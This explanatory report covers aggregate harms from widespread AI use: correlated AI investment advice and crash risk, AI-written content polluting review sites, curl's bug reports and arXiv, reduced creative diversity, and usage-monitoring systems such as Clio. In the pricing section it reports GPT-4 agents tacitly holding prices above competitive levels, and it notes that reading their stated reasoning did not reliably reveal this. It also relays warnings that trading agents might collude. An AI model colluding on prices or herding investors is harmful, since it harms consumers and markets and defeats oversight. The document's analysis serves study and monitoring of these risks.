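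Each of these rules protects the client who has it, but they all respond to the same falling prices. Kohli compares them to portfolio insurance, a set of formulas that investors used to manage $60–90 billion of shares in October 1987 and that led them to sell into that month's crash. The worst falls were between 1.47 and 1.90 times as large with the always-on assistants as when Kohli kept the same opinions but had an adviser review each client only once a month, on staggered dates. These ratios are rough, since the estimate for assistants with 5% of the market is 1.82 plus or minus 0.79.

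A supervisor who watched ordinary volatility would miss the danger, which appeared in fast crashes. Even with assistants managing 15% of the market, annual volatility rose only from 19.5% to 19.7%. But when Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with assistants managing 10% of the market, the 39.7% fall became nearly nine percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, the lowest point was slightly higher than in reality because the assistants sold early and bought back before the bottom.

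### A fragility index

Since neither volatility nor the number of providers gives a warning, Kohli proposes a fragility index built from the assistants' trades:

F = Y σ √s / (1 − κ)

Here s is the standard deviation of the assistants' daily net buying or selling, as a fraction of all trading, and σ is the market's daily volatility. Y measures how far a given amount of trading moves prices. The last term, κ, measures feedback. If a 1% fall makes the assistants sell enough to cause another 0.5% fall, κ is 0.5, and the successive falls add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%. Every input is either a public price or a sum over clients, so platforms could compute the index together without showing one another their clients' trades.

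To test the index, Kohli created 240 simulated economies with widely different settings, calculated the index from the first half of each one, and used it to predict the worst falls in the second half. In the 80 economies left out of the fitting, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls. The share of the market that assistants managed explained 23%, the correlation of their views 12%, and the concentration of providers none. Leaving κ out of the index did not change how much it explained, so the useful part of the index is the size of the assistants' combined trades, scaled by how easily prices move.

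The 80 economies were new to the index, but they all came from the same simulator, in which prices follow the square-root rule that is also built into the index. A real market might not follow that rule, so 0.56 probably overstates how well the index would work there.

### Where the two simulations agree

Both studies conclude that adding providers would not make AI advice independent. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Kohli took the figure of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. If their seven models are unrepresentative, Kohli's effective number will be wrong too.

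Much of the studies' apparent disagreement about whether correlated opinions endanger the whole market comes from how many stocks each market contains. Ross and colleagues' market has only one, so a trader who thinks it overpriced has nothing else to buy. Kohli's has 20, and most opinions cancel out across them. They cancel only if the assistants disagree about which companies are better, not if they all come to believe that stocks in general will fall. Kohli's test of false bad news shows this. When the news reached every assistant, the market fell by about 1.2%, whatever the mix of providers. When it reached only one provider's assistants, the market fell by about 1% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.2% if it served 10%. So the number of providers matters when one of them makes a mistake of its own.

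Neither study observed real customers' orders. Kohli's assistants follow fixed rules and are not language models, and Kohli notes that data on trading by real AI assistants do not yet exist at scale. The other study uses real language models as traders, but its market is much simpler. Nobody has yet put real language models in a realistic market. Professional traders might learn to anticipate the assistants' selling, which could dampen a crash or make it happen sooner.

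### AI traders that herd less than people

Some experiments suggest the opposite. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic studies of herding with language models as the investors. In these experiments, each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and then decides whether to trade. Economists call it an information cascade when successive participants ignore their own hints and follow the others.

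Language models were more independent than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private hint 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the financial professionals in the original experiment. Cascades accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd where that was profitable, but they still passed up most of these opportunities.

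Experiments on price bubbles are similarly encouraging. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models kept prices close to an asset's real value in a set-up that tends to produce bubbles and crashes when people trade. Their portfolios were also more alike than people's, which suggests that they used a narrower range of strategies. *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that this stability may only reflect how similar the AI traders were, and finds that different models can behave quite differently in the same market.

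These results are compatible with an effective number of two. Hansen and Lee tested whether models copy each other when each has different information. But a million people who ask one assistant about the same headline all supply the same information, and they can get the same answer without copying each other. The experiment is good evidence against copying as a cause of herding, the tendency to follow a crowd. It provides little evidence about the cause that matters most for a provider, which is many people giving the same information to one assistant.

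There is also evidence that models give too much weight to whatever a user shows them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a study in which models largely copied an analyst's rating in the report they were reading, even when the rating was fake. A laboratory test that gave each user a different hint would make such a model's advice look varied, and so would underestimate how similar its advice would be in a market where everyone reads the same analyst.

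### Measuring herding in real trades

Economists have measured herding among human investors for decades. The standard method, which Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published in 1992, looks at a group of investors, such as pension funds, and asks whether they bunch together on one side of a trade more often than chance would explain. For one share in one period, the measure is

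H = |b − p| − E

where b is the proportion of buyers among the group's members who traded that share, and p is the same proportion across all shares. E is the average gap between b and p that would arise by chance if everyone decided independently.

Suppose 100 customers of AI advisers trade a particular share in a week when half of the group's trades across all shares are purchases. If 65 of the 100 buy, the gap is 0.15. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04, so H is 0.11, a sign of substantial herding. When the three economists applied the measure to 769 American pension funds, the average H was only 0.027.

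Because H subtracts p, it cannot detect a general sell-off. If 80% of the group's trades in every share are sales, b and p are both 0.2 and the gap is zero. H can detect the crowding into single shares that similar opinions cause in Kohli's simulation, but the market-wide selling that automatic rules cause would show up only in the group's total trades.

Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this measure to live trading by AI agents. The obstacle is getting the data. An analyst would need to know who traded what across many firms and which traders were following an AI system, but each firm has only its own records. Most research on AI agents that trade together uses simulated markets. Public contests offer real trades but have too few traders. In one contest the survey describes, six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. With so few traders, the average gap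 from chance alone is about 0.16, which would hide the herding in the example above.

An AI provider could apply the same formula to its answers. For each widely held share, it could compare the proportion of replies that favour buying with the proportion across all shares, and count how many people asked within the same hour. This would show crowding in the advice before anyone traded on it. However, it would cover only one provider's users and would not show what they did with the advice.

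### What the Bank of England has concluded so far

The Bank of England is working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would behave alike and so make market stress worse. Breeden (2026) describes this work in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter from the Bank's deputy governor to a parliamentary committee. The work may also explore whether firms could reduce the problem by giving their agents goals that take account of public policy. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a news report from Hong Kong, the partners are the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, and they are also considering circuit breakers and emergency switches that would limit or halt trading.

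In April 2026 Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) contains the same judgement and a request for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

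The warnings have since become sharper. In June Breeden said that agents could amplify volatility if they all responded the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the same committee, said that trading agents might collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, individually and in groups.

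These statements describe what could happen, and none reports that AI agents have already caused a sell-off. The Bank's evidence on adoption comes mainly from the financial industry, through surveys, roundtables and meetings with firms. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to sell and then places the order themselves would probably appear in that evidence as an ordinary customer.

### One pricing tool for many landlords

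Shared advice can also distort prices outside finance. Suppose a tenant compares five apartment buildings whose landlords all set their rents with the same software. If the rents have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for M gives 1.1 effective landlords, so the tenant has much less choice than it seems.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them, and that this weakened competition. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

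RealPage and the department agreed to settle in November 2025. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it accepted a court-appointed monitor. It also agreed that its software would stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, and that it would remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least a year old.

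The government accused the landlords of sharing information that competitors normally keep from each other, so this case, unlike that of the million savers, involved conduct to forbid. Similar rents would have been weak evidence on their own, because all the landlords in a city face the same demand for housing. An investigator would have to compare landlords who use the software with similar ones nearby who don't.

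General-purpose assistants could produce a similar result without any confidential data. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers and quickly settled above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. The RealPage settlement would not prevent this, since it mainly restricts which data the software may use. Reading the models' reasoning would not reliably reveal it. In another study in the survey, the model whose stated reasons best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level, so an investigator would have to examine the prices themselves.

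## Measuring pollution of shared information

Market problems eventually show up in prices, but no price falls when a shop's reviews or a field's research papers get worse, so an analyst has to define "worse" before measuring it. Information pollution is a fall in the average value, reliability or variety of a shared body of text. It can happen even when every text is lawful and useful to its author. In the kettle example, every added review was truthful, but the share of useful reviews fell from 20% to 2%.

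Measuring the value of texts takes a lot of work because somebody has to read and judge them. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how much of a collection is AI-written, which is easier.

### Estimating the AI share without judging any text

It is difficult to tell whether AI wrote a particular text, and a wrong answer can hurt someone. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its latest winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the question is unresolved.

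The AI share of a whole collection is easier to estimate, because language models use some words far more often than people do. Suppose a marker word such as "commendable" appears in 1 in 1,000 texts by people and in 10 in 1,000 texts by AI. In a new collection, it appears in 3 in 1,000. If h is the human rate, a the AI rate, x the observed rate and α the share of texts that AI wrote, then

x = (1 − α) h + α a

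and solving for α gives

α = (x − h) / (a − h) = (3 − 1) / (10 − 1) ≈ 22%

This is almost no use for judging any single text. Of every 1,000 texts, 997 do not contain the word, and people wrote roughly a quarter of those that do.

The collection has to be large. In 1,000 texts, the word could easily appear once or five times by chance instead of three times, and the estimate would then be 0% or 44%. In 100,000 texts, it would appear about 300 times, give or take 17, so the estimate would vary by only about two percentage points in either direction.

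Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, introduced this approach and used many words at once. From reference texts by experts and by AI, they estimated how probable each sentence would be if a person had written it, P, and if AI had, Q. They then looked for the α that best explains all n sentences x₁, …, xₙ together, meaning the one that maximises

Σ log [(1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α Q(xᵢ)]

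*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that AI had substantially modified or written between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences held after the release of ChatGPT. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to answer the authors' replies.

### What biases the estimate

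The formula assumes that h and a are the same as in the reference texts. But writing styles change, and people pick up words from what they read, including AI text. If people now use the marker word in 2 in 1,000 texts, the true share in the example is (3 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 12.5%, a little over half the original estimate of 22%.

Editing has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. If people delete the word from half of their AI drafts, *a* falls to 5 in 1,000 and the true share is 50%. The same happens if a newer model uses the word half as often. Once a word becomes notorious as a sign of AI, careful users probably remove it first, so the best markers may also become unreliable fastest. Light use of AI affects the estimate less. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, a 2026 study that uses the method, cites earlier tests in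 which AI proofreading of a human text raised the estimate only slightly and the overall error was below 3.5%. Those tests can't rule out errors from later changes in style.

The reference texts may also come from the wrong people. Researchers in one country or field might have favoured "commendable" long before ChatGPT. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) describes a useful check: run the method on publications from 2021, when the true AI share was practically zero, and treat any share it finds as an error. The researchers also estimated each group's share twice, once against a common reference and once against the group's own earlier writing, to see how much the estimate changed.

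Errors are larger for single texts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, applied the word-frequency method to texts of known origin. Human texts averaged 0.149 instead of 0, and AI texts averaged 0.888 instead of 1. This is probably partly because scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, so errors at either end move them towards the middle. An analyst who knows these averages can correct for them with the formula for the marker word. If a collection's texts average 0.30, the AI share is (0.30 − 0.149) / (0.888 − 0.149), or about 20%.

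### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay and colleagues used the same idea for the largest recent estimate. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026. A detector's flag works like a marker word, since it appears on some human pages and is missing from some AI ones. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors raised false alarms, and texts of known origin to measure how often the detectors missed AI writing.

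After these corrections, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. It ranged from about 6% on American university and government sites to nearly 30% on .com sites.

AI text makes up less than 24% of what a reader sees when browsing the web. Its share was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, which are mostly those of small businesses, local groups and individuals. Averaged over the whole period, the best-connected group held about 4% of the pages, but someone who followed links at random would have spent about 30% of their time there.

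The 24% also does not measure pollution, because it includes pages that have not made the web worse for anyone, such as those where AI only tidied the grammar or wrote a restaurant's opening hours.

### Security reports to curl

Anyone can report a possible security flaw in curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its maintainers assess every report, so their records show how many were useful as well as how many arrived. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about two reports a week had arrived in the first half of 2025. About 20% were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping, but each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece, for a total of 3 to 24 hours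 of work a week.

Asking people whether they had used AI did not work as a measurement. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that curl added this question to its reporting form, and that people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports. In early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

The reports then improved. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% identified real vulnerabilities, or roughly six every ten weeks, compared with one before. His *ignore the slop* (2026), published in October, says that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. Measuring pollution by the share of reports that involved AI would have made it appear to be getting worse, because that share rose to 100% even as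 the average report became about three times as likely to be right.

The curl maintainers were nevertheless worse off. In May, *The pressure* (2026) put the rate at more than one report a day, and Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (May 18, 2026), reported 18 in 24 hours, as many as curl used to get in two months. The October 24 issue describes several days with about 10 each. Maintainers can discard a false report, but a true one requires a patch and a public notice. The problem had changed from pollution to the kind of strain that courts and complaints offices face. That month, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), curl started to handle less serious reports in public, hoping more people would share the work.

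An accurate report can also have very little value. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had chosen to join, sent the project 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg counts 5 real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 reports that were not bugs at all, and 1 whose suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. He finds that AI tends to uncover problems no user has run into. The 11% rate of real vulnerabilities is not strictly comparable with April's 15–16%, because curl had raised its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability in the meantime.

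### Papers on arXiv

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has seen a similar surge but knows less about the quality of what it receives. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its own counts: 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Had the earlier growth simply continued, there would have been about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, or some 15,600 fewer than arXiv received.

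The 15,600 extra papers are not a count of papers written by AI, since AI also helped with many papers that scientists would have written anyway. Some of the extra papers may also be good. The burden on arXiv is clearer, since September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers. From October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as Torres (2026) notes in *No. 028*, a newsletter about AI in science. Submissions still reached 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

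The research institute Data & Society reports that arXiv's rejection rate, once low and stable, has climbed sharply since 2023, a possible sign that submissions have got worse. But the rate also depends on arXiv's rules, and 404 Media reports that arXiv has been enforcing its rules on computer science reviews and opinion pieces more strictly. Data & Society also reports that moderators used to skim abstracts and treat clear prose as a rough sign of competent work. Empty papers are now equally fluent, so moderators have to read more carefully to find them, and they would have to do so even if the share of bad papers had stayed the same.

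Fabricated references are a more direct measure of reliability, because a paper that cites a non-existent source is defective whoever wrote it. The Next Web describes a study that found at least one fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise from a very low level. This measure misses papers that cite real sources but add nothing to them.

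### Better stories that are more alike

Texts can become less varied even as the quality of each one rises. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. At random, writers were given no help, or could get one story idea from GPT-4, or could get up to five. Another 600 people, who did not know which writers had been offered help, read and rated six stories each.

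| Compared with writers who had no AI ideas | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of each story, as rated by readers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, such as the chance of being publishable | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The weakest writers gained the most, and the most creative ones hardly gained at all. Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with a model that turns each story into a list of numbers, so that stories with similar content get similar lists. They compared each story's list with the average of the others in its group. The increases in similarity equal 9–11% of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was only 8.1 points, and nobody tested whether a reader would notice them.

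Readers could rate the stories as more novel even when they were more alike because each reader saw only six. They could not have noticed an idea that recurred across all 198 stories from the two AI groups.

Later studies mostly agree that AI reduces diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments from four studies and found that people with AI help produced less diverse ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations (margin of error 0.40 to 1.33). *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a replication in which people brainstormed with ChatGPT, and another study in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. The size of the effect is much less certain. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than ideas from people in all five datasets, but the gap ranged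 from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. That study tested the models by themselves, and a person who edits an AI idea may restore some of the variety.

Using a different company's model may do little to reduce the narrowing. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) tested whether the narrowing comes from relying on one particular model. They found that different models also gave highly similar answers, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. In another study, reported by The Decoder, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe phone cases.

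Average similarity is hard to interpret, and a count is often clearer. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a reanalysis of a task in which people invented toys. Only 6% of the ideas they had with ChatGPT's help were unique, compared with 100% of those they had alone. Ecologists have a more informative count, which they use for species. If pᵢ is the share of texts that contain idea i, the effective number of ideas is

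1 / Σ pᵢ²

If 100 people each propose a different toy, the effective number of ideas is 100. If 50 people propose the same toy and the other 50 each propose a different one, there are 51 distinct ideas but the effective number is only 3.9, because two proposals picked at random match about a quarter of the time.

### When more AI text does no harm

Variety matters when people use a collection to find something new, as readers of fiction and toy companies do. But a less varied collection is not always worse. If a hundred people ask how to treat a burn, they should all get the same correct answer.

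A fall in average value can also be harmless. If people add m texts of average value w to n texts of average value v, the new average is

(n v + m w) / (n + m)

This is lower than v whenever w is, even if every new text is worth something to somebody. Whether anyone loses depends on how people read. A shopper who opens ten reviews at random loses a lot. A cook who searches a recipe site for its highest-rated lentil soup loses nothing when 900 mostly mediocre recipes are added, and gains if one of them is excellent. The maintainers of curl can't read only the best reports, because one they skip might describe a serious flaw, so even good reports add to their work.

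AI can also raise the average quality of shared information. An engineer who struggles to write in English may know about a real bug, and a clear AI-written report is better for everyone than a confusing one or none at all. Volume alone is therefore a poor measure, because the number of reports could double through more engineers like this one or through more slop.

A better method is to take a random sample and have people grade it. If 20% of a site's reviews are useful, a sample of 400 will usually give a figure within four percentage points of that, so a fall to 10% would be obvious. The graders should also record how long each text took to check and whether it repeated a point they had already seen. Researchers can check for a shift in standards like the one at curl by mixing in texts from previous years without telling the graders which ones they are. If the old texts now get lower grades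 than they did before, the graders have become stricter.

The owner of the collection is in the best position to measure its pollution. A provider knows which texts its own model wrote, without relying on marker words, but it doesn't know which of them end up on a review page.

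## Summarising what users ask for across a whole service

A shop can grade a sample of its reviews because they are all on its website. The AI provider has the conversations in which people asked for those reviews, but they are mixed in with millions of others about homework, recipes and computer code. No team could read them all, and most users would not want anyone to read their conversations.

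A provider can summarise these conversations in two ways. In open-ended discovery, software groups similar conversations and describes each group, without preset categories. With fixed questions, software sorts conversations into categories chosen in advance, such as "dealing with government". Discovery can reveal unexpected uses, while fixed categories can show whether a known use is growing.

### How Clio discovers topics

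The best-documented discovery system is Clio, which Anthropic built to analyse conversations with its assistant, Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works.

Clio first extracts attributes from each conversation. A simple program counts the messages, and a language model identifies the language and writes a sentence or two about what the user wanted, leaving out private details. If a driver describes getting a ticket outside a dentist's on Mill Road, the summary might be "write an appeal against a parking fine".

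Next, an embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the k-means algorithm groups similar lists into clusters. The analyst picks the number of clusters, k, which can be many thousands. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its summaries. It repeats these last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

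Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, so that no cluster describes only one person or a few people. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description. A model then removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio groups them into broader ones, and groups those again. For example, one user in a public collection of chats asked for a caption for a short video about why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio put this request in a cluster about social media captions, which was part of a larger one about social media content, itself part of one about digital marketing. An analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down, or view the clusters on a map and colour them by language or growth rate.

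Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### How far to trust the clusters

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on topics they had chosen. Clio sorted the conversations into 20 broad categories and got 94% right, compared with 5% for random guessing. It got 84% right on a second set about harmful or unethical subjects. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

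This test was easier than real use. Clio formed its own small clusters, but the researchers then gave it the 20 correct categories to sort them into. Each test conversation also started from a single topic, whereas real users move between topics. Staff therefore read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. That helps when looking for misuse but is a drawback when looking for aggregate harm, because the summary would leave out the harmless request for a parking appeal.

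Clio's clusters were fairly accurate. In a check of 5,904 assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. But a cluster's size is not a count of how often a behaviour occurs, because Clio can produce several clusters that describe the same behaviour. The boundaries may also change from one run to the next, so a cluster may grow by 20% only because it now covers part of what a neighbouring cluster covered before.

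### The accounts that wanted the same keywords

Clio has caught abuse that a check on single conversations would have missed. In one case, it found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. Website owners often want such keywords, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff with permission to read flagged conversations then investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce search-engine spam, and removed them.

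Clio grouped the conversations by meaning. Software that looks for matching text might have missed the network, and Tamkin and colleagues report that it would have missed several of the abuse cases they uncovered.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The spam cluster was large and involved many accounts, so it would probably have met the minimum sizes anyway. But without a link to the accounts, staff could not have investigated or removed them.

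That investigation was necessary because the cluster alone did not prove coordination. A thousand strangers asking for help with parking fines would look much the same on the map, with many accounts, one topic and no broken rules. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone for appearing in a cluster.

### What has come since

Since Clio appeared in December 2024, much of the work has combined it, or similar systems, with fixed categories. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used it to match more than four million Claude conversations to a list of tasks in American occupations. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* added figures for more than 150 countries and every US state. The original Clio had left out geographic analysis as a precaution against misuse. Anthropic (2026) introduced "primitives", a set of simple standard measures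 of how people use Claude.

Google has gone further in combining the two methods. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images. Urania, a Google system that adds formal privacy guarantees, produced roughly 800 clusters. A model then answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted an object removed, and the researchers saw only the percentage of yes answers in each cluster. Another recent system, *CALLIOPE* (2026), does not use embeddings.

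The same combination would suit detecting aggregate harm. Analysts might find a growing cluster of complaint letters through discovery, then use a fixed question to count how many were addressed to a public body.

### Where the 1% figure comes from

Schmitz and colleagues cite a finding that about 1% of requests to Gemini seek help in dealing with government. It comes from *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which used a fixed list of categories to classify 14.7 million interactions with the Gemini app, Google's AI search and its interface for developers, all from two weeks in April 2026.

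Their method also begins with discovery. Software removed personal details from the conversations, then a model judged whether each one was part of somebody's job and wrote a summary of it. A clustering program sorted the summaries into about 550,000 clusters, averaging 27 conversations each, and a model assigned each cluster to a category. For conversations outside work, the categories came from the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they do in a day. The model chose one of 17 broad categories, then a narrower one within it, and so on. The software shuffled the options each time because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

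One of the 17 categories is government services and civic obligations, in which the largest group of requests was about getting licences and paying taxes, fines or fees. A parking appeal would probably fall there. In the US, the category's share of non-work conversations was almost twenty times its share of people's time. The 1% may be somewhat high for an ordinary month, since American tax returns are due in mid-April. Iscenko and colleagues warn that the dates may have inflated the figures for tax-related occupations.

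To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model write 2,751 non-work conversations for known categories, including vague fragments and messages with typos. Three people also reviewed real clusters and the labels the system had given them.

| Level of the time-use list | Categories | Correct on invented conversations | Labels that reviewers found reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 17 | 73% | 98% |
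| Intermediate | 108 | 43% | 96% |
| Detailed | 456 | 24% | 92% |

The two measures differ so much partly because the categories overlap. An adult who asks how to build a nest box with a ten-year-old belongs in one broad category if the child lives with them, and in another if the child is a visiting nephew. The system has no way to determine which is right, but a reviewer would accept either. The invented conversations therefore understate the system's accuracy, and the reviewers' judgments probably overstate it, because they only had to say whether a label was acceptable.

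For a category that holds only 1% of conversations, the main danger is that others end up in it by mistake. The formula for marker words works here too. Suppose the system recognises 73% of government conversations and wrongly adds 0.3% of all the others. An observed share of 1% then means a true share of

(1 − 0.3) / (73 − 0.3) ≈ 0.96%

If the classification model wrongly adds 0.6%, an observed share of 1% means a true share of only 0.55%. The direction of a change is more reliable than the level, because the observed share rises whenever the true share does, as long as the error rates stay the same. But the observed share understates the growth. If the true share doubled from 0.55% to 1.1%, the observed share would rise only from 1% to about 1.4%. A provider that switches to a new classification model would have to run both models side by side for a while to find out how their error rates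 differ.

Even an exact share is not enough to work out the number of requests. The Gemini app has more than 900 million monthly users, so if each had one conversation a month, 1% of conversations would be more than 9 million. If everyone then used Gemini twice as much, public offices could receive twice as many AI-written letters while the share stayed at 1%.

### What both methods miss

A fixed list cannot reveal a harm that nobody thought to put on it. Google's system has to choose from the list, so it files a new use under the closest existing category. With a list of occupational tasks, for example, the flood of security reports to curl would probably have been classed as software testing. Discovery is better at finding new uses, but only once they are common enough to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, however serious, and can't prove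 a pattern is absent.

Many aggregate harms also look like normal topics. Clio can colour its map by how concerning each conversation is, on a scale from 1 to 5, which helps analysts find misuse. But a polite parking appeal scores 1, so a cluster of a million of them also averages 1. With financial advice, even the size of the cluster may be the same in a calm week and in a panic, while the assistant's answers about people's savings shift from "hold" to "sell". Clio's main published analysis groups conversations by what the user asked for, but to detect herding, a monitor would also have to extract what the assistant recommended.

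Business traffic is largely missing from these summaries. The published Clio results exclude all of Anthropic's business customers, including those who use Claude through its API, which lets other companies build products on the model. Anthropic's safety staff can analyse some API traffic, but not traffic from certain organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data. Google does not log the text of paid API requests, so Iscenko and colleagues could count them by country but not classify them.

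This gap could hide a lot of letters. Schmitz and colleagues point out that claims companies have long used templates to submit compensation claims in bulk, in return for a share of the payout. If such a company built a parking appeals service on a paid API, its letters would be missing from both providers' published figures, even if it sent more than all individual users combined.

Chat records also don't show what happened next. Iscenko and colleagues stress that a completed conversation does not mean the user achieved anything. Later messages occasionally offer clues. For example, if someone returns with the office's reply and asks how to answer it, they probably sent the first letter. But people who got what they wanted have less reason to come back, so these clues would overrepresent failed appeals.

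### What to record besides the topic

An analyst cannot tell from a topic such as "parking appeals" whether any particular office is in trouble, so a monitor for aggregate harm needs at least four fields besides the topic.

| Field | Parking appeals | Advice about shares |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The office that will receive the appeal | The share in question |
| Action taken | Explained the rules, drafted a letter or submitted it | Gave information, recommended a sale or placed the order |
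| Time | The week | The hour |
| Degree of similarity | How alike the letters are | How many replies favour selling |

For a public service, the destination matters most of these, and current systems are worst at keeping it. Clio's privacy scale treats details that could identify a specific organisation or institution as private, so its summaries may well drop the name of the parking office. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures can hide clusters about some organisations. A provider could instead check each conversation against a list of public bodies before summarising it, and keep only the name of the body.

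Sampling can also hide a rise that the full data would show. Suppose appeals to one office rise from 1,000 to 1,400 a week, and a provider's AI drafts a third of them. The provider's count rises from about 333 to 467, far more than the usual chance variation of about 18. In a 1% sample, the count rises from about three to about five, which could easily be chance. Google's rules would hide both of those sample counts, because they suppress any breakdown with fewer than 10 users. Processing 100 million conversations would cost about $49,000 at the price Tamkin and colleagues give, so cost is not a strong reason to rely on samples.

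The action matters because an explanation of the appeal rules adds nothing to the office's queue unless the user then writes a letter, while a submitted form adds to it at once. Iscenko and colleagues similarly separate work conversations into requests for information, requests for a draft and requests to complete the whole task. The last kind may be growing, since Anthropic reported in 2025 that the share of conversations in which users delegated complete tasks had risen from 27% to 39%. When an agent submits a form, the provider can take the action, the destination and the exact time from the agent's logs, without using a model to infer them.

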